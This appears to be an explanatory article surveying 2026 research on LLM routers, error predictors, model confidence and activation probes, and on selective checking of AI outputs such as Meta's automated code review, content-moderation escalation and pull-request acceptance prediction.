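On CARROT/SPROUT, some pairs of leading routers chose different models for as many as 70% of questions. Their overall scores were still close because each router in a pair gained about as many right answers from these disagreements as it lost.

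The study also measures the probability that a router ranks a model that got a question right above one that got it wrong, which is a within-question AUROC. The nearest-neighbour router scored between 0.67 and 0.89. A fixed ranking of the models from strongest to weakest would usually also score above 0.5, so these scores don't show that the router learned anything about individual questions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *LLMRouterBench*, using different models and questions. They tested one pool of 20 small models and one of 13 leading models from 2025. The table shows average accuracy across datasets.

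| Pool | Best single model | Best router | Best model for each dataset | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small models | 68.0% | 71.9% | 73.1% | 91.6% |
| 13 leading models | 66.0% | 68.6% | 69.2% | 85.7% |

The fourth column shows what a router would score if it knew only which dataset a question came from and always used the model that did best on that dataset. No router beat this score on average. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that routers mostly tell apart broad kinds of question, such as maths and code.

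The best router in both pools was a version of Avengers, which several of the paper's authors helped build. It sorts past questions into 64 clusters and sends each new question to the model that did best on its cluster. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, Avengers picked a successful model 24.6% of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random choice.

Li and colleagues also tested OpenRouter's automatic router, a commercial product. It averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets it could run, whereas sending every query to GPT-5, one of the models it could choose, would have scored 65.6%. The router's choices cost about a quarter less than using GPT-5 for everything.

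### Six commercial routers

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, such as a cheaper and a higher-quality mode of the same product. The authors all work at the company Fastino Labs and propose their own router, so they have an interest in showing that existing products do badly. In August 2026 they sent each router 800 questions in eight categories, recorded which model it chose and generated the answers themselves.

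The baseline router chooses randomly between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with set probabilities. Its expected cost and accuracy are weighted averages of the two models' figures, so adjusting the probabilities can match any budget between their costs. For example, OpenRouter's medium setting cost $43 per 1,000 questions and got 76.1% right. Gemini 3.7 Flash costs about $6 per 1,000 questions and Opus 5 about $139, so the baseline would cost the same as OpenRouter if it sent roughly 28% of questions to Opus 5, and it would get 81.6% right.

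None of the 14 settings beat the coin-flip baseline, and 13 were significantly worse, by 1.4 to 10.5 points. The one that was not significantly worse was vLLM Semantic Router, which Wang and colleagues had fitted on their own training data.

The comparison disadvantages routers that didn't yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had come out less than two weeks before the tests. For those routers, Wang and colleagues also used a coin toss between two older models as a baseline. With this adjustment, five of the 14 settings performed within the margin of error of the coin toss, and the other nine still did worse.

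Even against the fairer baseline, a router's result depends on which models it uses as well as on its predictions. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 at about 4% of the cost. A router that spreads questions over many weaker models will lose to that pair even if it predicts errors well. Orca, which did worst, used 96 different models.

Wang and colleagues also examined what the routers' choices depended on.

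A question's difficulty was measured by the share of 26 models that got it wrong. Among pairs of questions that differed in difficulty and had gone to models of different strength, the harder question went to the stronger model only 59% of the time in the best setting, where 50% would mean no relationship between difficulty and model strength.

**Answer length.** Questions with long answers tended to be harder, so a router that responded to difficulty would send them to stronger, costlier models. Five of the 14 settings, however, tended to use costlier models for questions with short answers. Several others, including both Nadir settings, sent questions with longer answers to costlier models, so this fault is less widespread than the weak response to difficulty.

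Most routers sent nearly all the questions from a given dataset to the same model. On a scale where 0 means a router's choice is unrelated to the dataset and 1 means the dataset determines it, 13 settings scored between 0.36 and 0.79. Within a single dataset, most routers showed almost no tendency to send harder questions to stronger models.

Sorting queries by source can predict differences between groups of queries, but few or none within a group. It can also fail when the mix of questions changes. If the maths questions in a router's training data are hard, the router will learn to send all maths to an expensive model, including easy questions such as a child's homework.

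### When a stronger model helps

A weak response to difficulty sounds like a plain failure, but Wang and colleagues show that the usual way of scoring routers rewards it. They use the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability σ(θ − *d*). As before, σ is the logistic function. If the stronger model has ability θ₁ and the weaker one θ₂, the gain from using the stronger one is

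gain = σ(θ₁ − *d*) − σ(θ₂ − *d*)

The table works this out for abilities of 2 and 0.

| Difficulty | Stronger model right | Weaker model right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| −1 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The gain from using the stronger model is largest at difficulty 1, halfway between the two models' abilities. Both models get very easy questions right and very hard ones wrong, so a router that can send only a few questions to the stronger model should send those of middling difficulty. At difficulty 5, it would have to send about 25 questions to get one more right answer.

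The real results fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues paired Opus 5 with a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, and sent one fifth of the questions to Opus 5. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they sent the second-hardest fifth than when they sent the hardest fifth.

Scoring also explains why routers use costly models for short answers. Every right answer counts the same, but companies pay by the token, so a strong model costs least when its answers are short. When Wang and colleagues sent Opus 5 the 20% of questions with the shortest answers, the pair of models got 59.5% of all questions right for about $1 per 1,000 questions. Sending it the hardest 20% instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 points and cost more than 60 times as much.

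Part of the apparent benefit of routing by source had the same cause. At the two lowest budgets, routing by source beat the random baseline when Wang and colleagues charged each answer at its actual cost, but not when they charged a flat average price for every answer from a given model.

They argue that users would want the stronger model to attempt the hardest questions even if it will probably fail, and propose scoring routers accordingly. They acknowledge that this is a judgement about what users want. This scoring also favours routers like theirs, which sends every question above a difficulty threshold to Opus 5.

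### Predictable errors that don't help a router

Routing can work poorly even when errors are predictable, as the last row of the Rasch table shows. At difficulty 5, the stronger model is wrong 95% of the time. An error predictor that recognised such questions would be very useful for deciding which answers to check, but it would hardly help a router, because the weaker model fails too.

A predictor can be useful across a whole set of questions and still have no value for routing. Suppose half of a company's questions are easy and half are hard. Model A answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly, and model B answers 80% and 30%. A label marking each question as easy or hard predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 0.74. But A is better on both kinds, so a router that ignores cost should always pick A, and the label adds nothing to its accuracy.

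Wang and colleagues' router estimates difficulty from the activations of a separate model as that model reads the question, so it relies on model internals rather than metadata. Given two questions from the same source, it identified the harder one about 70% of the time, or 64% when its training data excluded that category of question. Both rates are clearly better than chance, but routing with it was no more accurate than routing by coin flip at any of the three budgets they report.

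Better difficulty estimates wouldn't have changed this. Wang and colleagues also simulated a router that was given every question's true difficulty and sent the hardest ones to Opus 5 first. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the cheap model, it stayed within 0.2 points of the coin flip. With gpt-oss-20b, it did 1.9 to 6.4 points worse than the coin flip, because the hardest questions also tended to have the longest and most expensive answers.

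So difficulty can be partly predictable, or even perfectly known, without improving routing. Lu and colleagues ignored cost and compared models with different strengths, so their results are good evidence that current methods can't predict well from a question's text which of several models will succeed where most fail. The results are much weaker evidence about whether one model's answers are riskier on one kind of question than on another, which the demand ratings in ADeLe predict fairly well.

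### How much of the oracle gap a router could close

The oracle gap may also exaggerate how badly routers do, because the oracle benefits from luck. Suppose that nine models each have a 30% chance of getting any question right, independently. At least one of them will be right on 96% of questions, so the oracle scores 96%. No router could be expected to score more than 30%, because nothing predicts which model will be right on a given question.

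Lu and colleagues tested for this kind of luck by having each model answer every Nine-by-30k question ten times and taking the majority answer. In the example with nine unreliable models, this would cut the oracle's score from 96% to about 35%, since few models would be right in most of their attempts. In the real data, the oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the oracle gap remained. Random variation between attempts therefore explains little of the gap.

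Repeated attempts can't rule out a lucky guess if the model guesses the same way every time, such as always choosing option B when it doesn't know the answer. This could matter a lot on multiple-choice tests. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested eight small open models on four benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice with four options per question.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Oracle | Difference | Gain of the best router | Share recovered |
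|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 2.6 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 1.5 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 2.3 points | 7.6% |

On MMLU, the best model missed 39.3% of the questions. If the other seven models had guessed on those, at least one would have been right on 87% of them. At least one was actually right on 78%. The shares for HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge are also below 87%. The gap on these three tests is therefore no larger than guessing could produce, although this doesn't show that the models were guessing. GSM8K answers are numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so its 20-point gap is harder to attribute to luck.

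Shihab and colleagues separate three quantities that discussions of the oracle gap often treat as one: the oracle's advantage over the best single model, the most that any router could gain from the information it has before an answer exists, and what a trained router actually gains. The second can never exceed the first, and a trained router can't be expected to gain more than the second.

Suppose half of a company's questions are about law and half are about maths. Model A gets 80% of the law questions and 60% of the maths questions right, while model B gets 70% of each, so both average 70%. The best router that sees only the field sends law to A and maths to B, and gets 75%. An oracle that always picks a correct answer when either model gives one would get 91% if the two models' errors are independent. The oracle gains 21 points over either model alone, but a router that sees only the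 field can gain at most 5. A trained router that gained 4 points would therefore achieve most of the improvement possible from the field alone, but less than a fifth of the oracle's.

The second quantity is hard to measure when a router reads the whole question. If a router fails, a better method might still find useful information in the question. Shihab and colleagues' data can't settle this either, because each benchmark had only 200 to 300 questions. For three routers they chose in advance, the 95% interval for the best one's gain over the best single model starts at zero on each benchmark and ends somewhere between 12 and 21 points. The intervals for the oracle's advantage are also wide, and the lower end for ARC-Challenge is only 1.6 points.

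If a label has only a few possible values, such as a field or a band of prompt lengths, a company can easily calculate how much it could contribute to routing before building a router. The company takes the accuracy of the best model for each value and averages these accuracies, weighted by how common each value is.

Li and colleagues' results also show how much a router could gain from knowing only which dataset a question came from. Choosing the best model for each dataset beats the best single model by 5.1 points among the small models and 3.2 points among the leading ones, while an oracle beats it by 23.6 and 19.7 points. The dataset gains are slightly overstated because they use test results to pick each dataset's best model. The best routers gained 3.9 and 2.6 points, about four fifths of what a perfect router could get from the dataset label alone.

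## Whether metadata adds to the answer and the model's confidence

Two employees of a company ask the same model who chairs a supplier's board, and both get the answer "The chair is Maria Lund." In one session the model had looked the name up on the supplier's website, and in the other it called no tool and answered from memory. Both answers make the same claim, so they are either both true or both false. But an employee who can't check the claim, and who knows about only one of the sessions, has more reason to trust the name if it came from the website.

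Suppose that names of this kind are right 95% of the time after a lookup and 69% of the time from memory. (The second figure fits an 18-month-old memory of an office that changes hands every four years on average.) If both kinds of session are equally common, someone who sees only the sentence can only use the average, 82%. Someone who also sees the session's log can raise that to 95% if there was a lookup or lower it to 69% if there wasn't. If two sessions give the same name, one after a lookup and one from memory, someone who sees both logs should trust both sentences equally, because the lookup supports the name in both.

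Bad circumstances don't always leave traces in an answer, as the identical sentences show. Someone who sees no need for the log could reply that such cases are rare, and that reading the answer is nearly always enough because a careful reader can detect traces such as a hedge, a vague phrase or an implausible figure.

### Faults that leave the answer unchanged

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests the identical-answers case experimentally. In a simulated support desk, a script handles every request correctly, and a program then inserts one faulty step into a correct run. Four of the fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged, just as an agent could refund the wrong order and still tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

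A judge model with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the correct runs just as often, because their requests and final replies were the same. Mohammadi therefore recommends paired discrimination, which is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the correct runs they came from. The judge's paired discrimination here is zero. When the same judge had to check each step, it flagged every fault and none of the 100 correct runs.

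The judge read the text of the steps, so the result doesn't show that counts and error codes would have been enough. It also can't show how often real errors leave no trace, because Mohammadi chose faults that leave none. Outdated facts are probably the most common real errors of this kind. When Llama-2-7B named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, the answer read just as it would have in 2022, when it was right.

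Even the full record may contain few signs of a failure. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a judge model rated how much each turn of failed dialogues and agent runs had to do with the failure. Few turns had much to do with it, and most of those came late. The judge was looking back over runs that had all failed, so someone watching a run as it happens would probably notice even less.

### Predicting success with and without the answer

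The evidence is stronger for the second premise, that a reader can detect the traces. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether other models had answered MMLU exam questions correctly. Like a nearest-neighbour router, it learns from a record of past questions and graded answers. They trained one version on the records of eight models and another on the record of Llama-3.1-8B alone, and varied how much information they gave each version. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's answers.

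| What the predictor sees | Trained on eight models | Trained on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.781 | 0.735 |
| Question and the chosen option | 0.852 | 0.810 |
| Question and the full response | 0.890 | 0.857 |

For the version trained on eight models, access to the response cuts the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 22% to 11%. Roughly two thirds of the gain comes from the chosen option (A, B, C or D) and the rest from how the response is worded. So an error predictor that uses only the question ranks pairs much less accurately than one that also uses the response, even when it has the whole question rather than just a label such as "law".

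Much of that gain, however, depends on whether the predictor can answer the question itself. Xiao and colleagues give this as the reason that seeing the chosen option helps, and their comparison of two larger models supports it. With the responses included, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's errors with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama3-70B predicted its own with 0.788. Without the responses, the two were almost level, at 0.753 and 0.747. Qwen2.5-72B is better at MMLU, so it can more often identify a wrong answer by comparing it with the right one.

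The employee who asked about the supplier's chair has no such knowledge. The log is redundant for a reader who already knows the answer, but a reader who knows nothing about the subject learns little from the chosen option. Metadata should therefore be most useful on questions the reader can't answer, which are also the ones people have most reason to ask a model.

The table shows what the answer adds to the question, whereas the redundancy argument is about what metadata adds to the answer. Xiao and colleagues tested this directly for one piece of metadata, the answering model's name. When they removed the name from a predictor that saw the question and the chosen option, the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, although the share of correct predictions fell by 2.6 points. They left out the full response because a predictor can learn to recognise a model from its phrasing. The redundancy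 argument therefore holds up quite well for this feature, because the name adds little to the chosen option and the full text partly reveals it.

A model's name is an easy case for the argument, though. A model answering exam questions from memory produces no failed lookups or retrieved documents to log, so these results don't show whether a record of tool use would be equally redundant.

### Confidence as a shared estimate of difficulty

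If a model's stated confidence were lower when its lookup had failed or its memory was weak, that confidence might already include everything useful in the metadata.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. Each model had to say yes or no before trying. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. (Their answers about maths and code had a messier structure.)

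Moran and Whiting then looked at questions where one model answered yes and another answered no. If confidence reflected a model's own abilities, the model that answered yes should do better on those questions. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the average correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance was only 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. A strong model that usually answers yes and a weak one that usually answers no will produce a positive correlation even if neither model's confidence reflects its own abilities.

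Maths seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that persisted among equally accurate models. But the reasoning models often solved the problem first and then reported whether they had succeeded. Such reports can be useful to a company, but producing them takes about as much computation as getting the answer.

The shared scale is not very accurate either. On the general-knowledge questions, the models' joint confidence in a question correlated at 0.59 with their joint performance on it. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed.

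If a model's confidence reflects how hard the question is much more than anything specific to that model, an outside predictor loses little by estimating difficulty from the question or from other models instead. But a predictor that only estimates difficulty will mostly duplicate the confidence. The metadata most likely to add information are facts the model doesn't have when it states its confidence, such as how long ago its training data ended or whether a later tool call timed out.

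Moran and Whiting also compared several predictors for one representative model per benchmark, or two for general knowledge. They measured the model's own confidence by asking it the same question 20 times and taking the share of yes answers. Consensus is the share of all models that said yes. The last two columns show simple classifiers based on surface features, such as hedging words, sentence count and length, first in the question alone and then in the question and the answer. All figures are AUROCs.

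| Benchmark and model | Own confidence | Consensus | Question features | Question and answer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.766 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.756 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.657 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.858 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.754 |
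| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.582 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.579 |

The consensus beat the model's own confidence in six of the seven rows and practically tied with it in the other. Question features did slightly worse than the model's confidence on average (0.58 against 0.62). Adding features of the answer helped in every row, by amounts ranging from 0.02 on MMLU-Pro to 0.32 on SciCode, where the answers are programs.

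These classifiers mix content with metadata because they use both hedging words and length. Althoubi's count of hedging words lost all its predictive value once length was held fixed, so some of the gain in the last column may be available from length alone.

A third kind of classifier used the question and the reasoning the model wrote while deciding whether to say yes. It beat the model's yes-or-no answers on LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro. On LegalBench it reached 0.788, while the model's answers did slightly worse than guessing. In those cases, the reasoning contained useful warning signs that the yes-or-no answers didn't reflect.

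### Asking about effort and ability

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, how much effort the task took, how able the model was to do it, and how pleasant it was.

Effort and ability often predicted errors better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, each model's best scale beat its confidence by an average of 0.067 AUROC for proprietary models and 0.089 for open ones. These averages somewhat overstate the new scales' advantage, because the best of seven scales, picked after seeing the results, will usually beat one fixed in advance. But when Bhattacharyya and colleagues added each scale to confidence, effort improved predictions the most. Pleasantness and the other emotional scales were nearly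 useless on their own.

The main results pool many kinds of task, so a rating could predict failure just by being higher for the kinds that models fail at. Models did report more effort on tasks that need slow, deliberate reasoning. But when Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked at each subject area separately, confidence was still rarely the best predictor. Effort was usually best for reasoning tasks, while confidence or ability was more often best for recalling facts. This makes sense, since recalling a wrong date takes no more effort than recalling the right one.

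These results don't contradict Moran and Whiting's, because here the models gave their ratings after answering, so a rating could reflect how the attempt had gone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim that the ratings reflect genuine self-monitoring.

They also checked the ratings against information available to an outsider. The effort ratings kept their predictive value after they controlled for prompt and response length, and the competence ratings largely kept theirs after they controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside source. Self-ratings therefore add something to those two kinds of metadata. These checks don't show whether length or difficulty would add anything to the self-ratings, which is the question that matters to a company that already collects self-ratings.

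### Confidence after a long task

An agent that has just finished a task can use its whole record of the task when it rates itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that helps. They ran 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt, which was worded slightly differently for each benchmark, told it to consider any errors it had met and how far it could rely on what it had found.

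Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models. The ability to tell successes from failures has not improved noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

On τ-bench, recent models have generally become better at giving higher confidence to their successful runs than to their failed ones, but from a low starting point. For all of the 15 models except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, accepting only the most confident runs gave about the same accuracy as accepting runs at random, and those two did only modestly better. The test had just 26 tasks, so it could have missed a weak signal.

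Still, this is a problem for the idea that confidence makes the log redundant. These agents could see the log, and their prompt pointed to the errors in it, but they mostly failed to turn it into a useful confidence score. A program that counted those errors would have had only a weak score to beat on τ-bench. It might still have done poorly, since the early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested on coding agents did little better than guessing within a task.

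### Reading the model's activations

If a model's reports about itself are unreliable, its activations might be a better source. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models at the moment each had read a question but not yet written anything. Their probe is very simple:

1. Average the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and do the same for those it got wrong.
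2. Draw a line from the second average to the first.
3. Score a new question by how far along that line its activations fall.

They trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained assessors on numerical representations of the question's text and asked each model for its confidence. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

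| Test questions | Question-text assessor | Stated confidence | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The assessor did slightly better than the probe on familiar questions, so a company whose questions stay much the same may have little need for activations. The probe was usually better on new subjects, probably because the assessor had learned which trivia topics the model tends to get wrong, and that doesn't help with a list of cities.

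The probe was weak on only some kinds of maths. It did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, but was close to guessing on GSM8K, where each problem takes several steps. Before a model starts such a problem, its activations may not contain much information about whether it will make a mistake at a later step. Every other method also did badly on GSM8K.

This comparison has no baseline that uses only simple facts about the question, such as its length or difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much such a baseline can matter. Kirin read one small model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on synthetic logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. In a first test, the activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens.

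Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each, including the prompt's length and the number of steps in the proof. The last column of the table shows how often each predictor favoured the right answer when the model had given both a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle.

| Predictor | AUROC across puzzles | Right answer favoured, same puzzle |
|---|---|---|
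| Token probabilities and puzzle facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Activations | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across puzzles, a handful of facts did as well as the activations, and the gain from combining the two was too uncertain to rule out zero. The facts-only baseline had some unfair help, because one of the facts was which option is correct, and nobody would know that for a new puzzle. The facts can't help distinguish between two answers to the same puzzle.

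The activations weren't essential there either. A simple word-counting classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens favoured the right answer 75% of the time. In this task, facts about the question were a good substitute for internals for finding the risky questions, and reading the text was a good substitute for choosing between answers. Kirin could not confirm the same-question result on GSM8K or on a second version of the model.

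### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether metadata adds to the answer would score four predictors on the same outputs: the base rate, metadata alone, the answer's content alone, and metadata and content together. The value of metadata to someone who already reads the answers is the combined predictor's score minus the content-only predictor's score. The same test with the model's confidence in place of content would show whether metadata adds to confidence.

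We can't infer that difference from the score for metadata alone. Suppose a reader flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The log shows no lookup for 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, which gives 0.65. If the reader's flags and the missing lookups are unrelated among the wrong answers, and also among the right ones, combining them gives 0.81. But if a missing lookup matters only because it makes an answer vaguer, and the reader already notices the vagueness, the combination stays at 0.75, even though the log alone still scores 0.65.

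Comparisons have to use the same items because error rates and difficulty vary so much between datasets. They also have to report results by type of task, and ideally by individual task. Otherwise, metadata could appear to add information when it only reflects differences between fields that a reader of the answers would notice anyway.

A weak content predictor makes metadata seem to add more than it does. In Kirin's first test, three programs made predictions from the same text. Word counting scored 0.641, one fine-tuned language model scored 0.770 and another scored 0.552. Anyone who had tried only the last model would have concluded that the text had little predictive value.

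None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions. Xiao and colleagues always gave their predictor the question along with the response, and Moran and Whiting's classifiers always included features of the question, so neither study has a score for the answer alone. Kirin came closest by testing within questions, but the puzzles involved no tools, dates or documents. For agents, the closest comparison is the one by Wang, Lyu and colleagues between a simple step limit and a monitor that read the run.

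Within-task results also require many samples, because a question is useful only if the model answers it correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. Kirin sampled four answers to each of the 1,164 puzzles, about 4,650 in all, and only 130 of the puzzles produced a usable pair.

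## Selective deployment

Selective deployment means using an AI system's outputs unchecked in some cases, and checking or withholding them in others. An organisation can fix a rule in advance for a whole class of cases, such as "a lawyer reads every answer about a law amended this year". It can also decide on each output separately, using a risk score that may include features that vary within a class. (Withholding has costs of its own, because it can change what the person expecting the output does, for example a clinician.)

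### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that an undetected error costs a company $50, a check costs $5, and a check catches every error. If an output has probability *p* of being wrong, accepting it costs $50 × *p* on average. Checking is cheaper when

*p* × cost of an error > cost of a check

With these costs, the company should check any output with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a check catches only a share *d* of the errors, the threshold becomes

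*p* > cost of a check / (*d* × cost of an error)

Reviewers who miss half of the errors would therefore raise the threshold to 20% and check less, because each check is less likely to catch an error.

The table applies these costs to the invented example of 1,000 answers, of which 600 were low-risk (10% wrong) and 400 high-risk (35% wrong). In the last row, a hypothetical second feature splits the low-risk answers into 300 with a 5% error rate and 300 with a 15% rate.

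| Rule | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 200 | $10,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Check the high-risk group | 400 | 60 | $5,000 |
| Also check the riskier half of the low-risk group | 700 | 15 | $4,250 |

Checking only the high-risk group costs the same as checking everything, because the low-risk group is exactly at the 10% threshold. Using the second feature saves $750 because it separates answers above the threshold from those below it.

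The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. A company that relied on the badly calibrated predictor from the same example, which gives risks of 1% and 2%, would check nothing and pay $10,000.

### Code review at Meta

Deployed systems often combine rules for whole classes of output with decisions on each output. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some code changes into Meta's software without a human reviewer.

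Many of these changes come from an AI agent that follows preset prompts called runbooks. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if, over the past 60 days, it caused no production incidents, engineers rarely undid its changes, and it produced enough changes to judge. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. These runbook rules use only metadata, so two runbooks that make identical changes can get different treatment because of their records.

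A machine-learning model then scores the risk of each change from a qualifying runbook. If the score is low enough, a language model reads the code and can still send the change to a person.

A runbook with no incidents in 300 changes could still have a true incident rate of about 1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an incident does. Meta's score threshold doesn't settle this, because it is a percentile. For trusted runbooks, it lets the safest 50% of changes pass, without limiting how many of those are bad.

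Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident (an invented figure), the rate is one in 167 among flagged changes and one in 2,250 among the rest. If reviewers catch every problem, reviewing the flagged changes is worthwhile when an incident costs more than 167 reviews, while the threshold for the rest is 2,250 reviews.

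RADAR has reviewed 535,290 code changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so these comparisons don't show that skipping human review is harmless. The rates are also calculated over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including ones it didn't add, some of which may never have reached production.

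According to a more informative footnote, experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If they were right, *d* was zero for those changes, and reviewing them would have been wasted effort.

### Escalation in content moderation

Content moderators face the same choice on a large scale. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether texts and videos broke a content policy, then trained a second, much simpler model to predict which judgements were wrong. The second model sent the riskiest cases to human reviewers.

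The predictor used the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether the model had answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive, none of which is context metadata. On the text dataset, removing the token probabilities raised costs more than removing any other input for most of the models. The videos came in 12 languages and three policy categories, which could have served as metadata, but the predictor used neither.

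Combining the signals improved the predictions on text. For GPT-4o mini, it raised the AUROC to 0.935, from 0.836 for the best single probability measure. Results on videos were mixed, and for some models a single measure ranked the errors better.

The savings are harder to establish. Bachar and colleagues report that always trusting GPT-4o mini on the text dataset would cost $127, and that escalating 148 of about 900 cases reduced this to $38. However, their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it correctly leaves out the cost of the error but then subtracts that cost as well.

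Working back from the published figures, about 100 of the 148 escalated cases were errors, and the model made about 50 more that nobody caught. An error costs about $0.85 and a review about $0.54. A plain count is therefore

50 × $0.85 + 148 × $0.54 ≈ $123

which is a saving of 3% rather than 70%. The same recount gives no clear saving for any of the other six models tested on text, and for five of them always trusting the model would have been cheaper.

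The predictor isn't the main cause of this. In this study, a review costs 64% as much as an error, so escalation is worthwhile only when the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Counting the savings twice halves that threshold to 32%, so the system probably escalated too many cases. Correcting the formula should improve the results somewhat.

If each error cost $50 and each review cost $5, escalating the same 148 judgements would be the cheapest option, at about $3,240. Checking all 900 would cost $4,500, and trusting every judgement would cost $7,500.

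### Predicting whether maintainers accept a pull request

The richest field data on selective deployment come from AI-written pull requests, which project maintainers merge or reject. Most studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, July 2026) reports F1 scores above 0.95 for predicting whether a pull request will be accepted, using only what is known when someone opens it. The features include the size of the change, the length of the title and description, and the popularity of the project. They exclude comments, test results and anything else recorded later.

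F1 combines precision, the share of predicted acceptances that are right, with recall, the share of actual acceptances that the predictor finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this study, maintainers accepted 91.8% of requests. A program that learns nothing and always predicts acceptance would therefore have a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of 2 × 0.918 / 1.918, or 0.957. The best trained model had an F1 of 0.958.

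That model's published precision and recall imply that it would recognise only about three of the 82 rejections in a batch of 1,000 requests. Its AUROC of 0.676 is a fairer summary. The model can rank requests somewhat better than chance, but it predicts acceptance for nearly all of them at the threshold used for the F1 score.

F1 scores from different samples aren't comparable either. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that maintainers had merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev, rejected 21.6% and left the rest open. Always predicting a merge would give an F1 of 0.83 on that sample. An F1 of 0.90 would therefore be a good result there but a poor one on the other sample.

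### Features that leak the outcome

Other studies report much better rankings, but often by using facts that don't yet exist when the prediction would be useful. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, January 2026) reports a model with an AUROC of 0.960 for pull requests from agents. Attributes of the submitter accounted for 76% of its explanatory power, compared with 69% for pull requests from humans.

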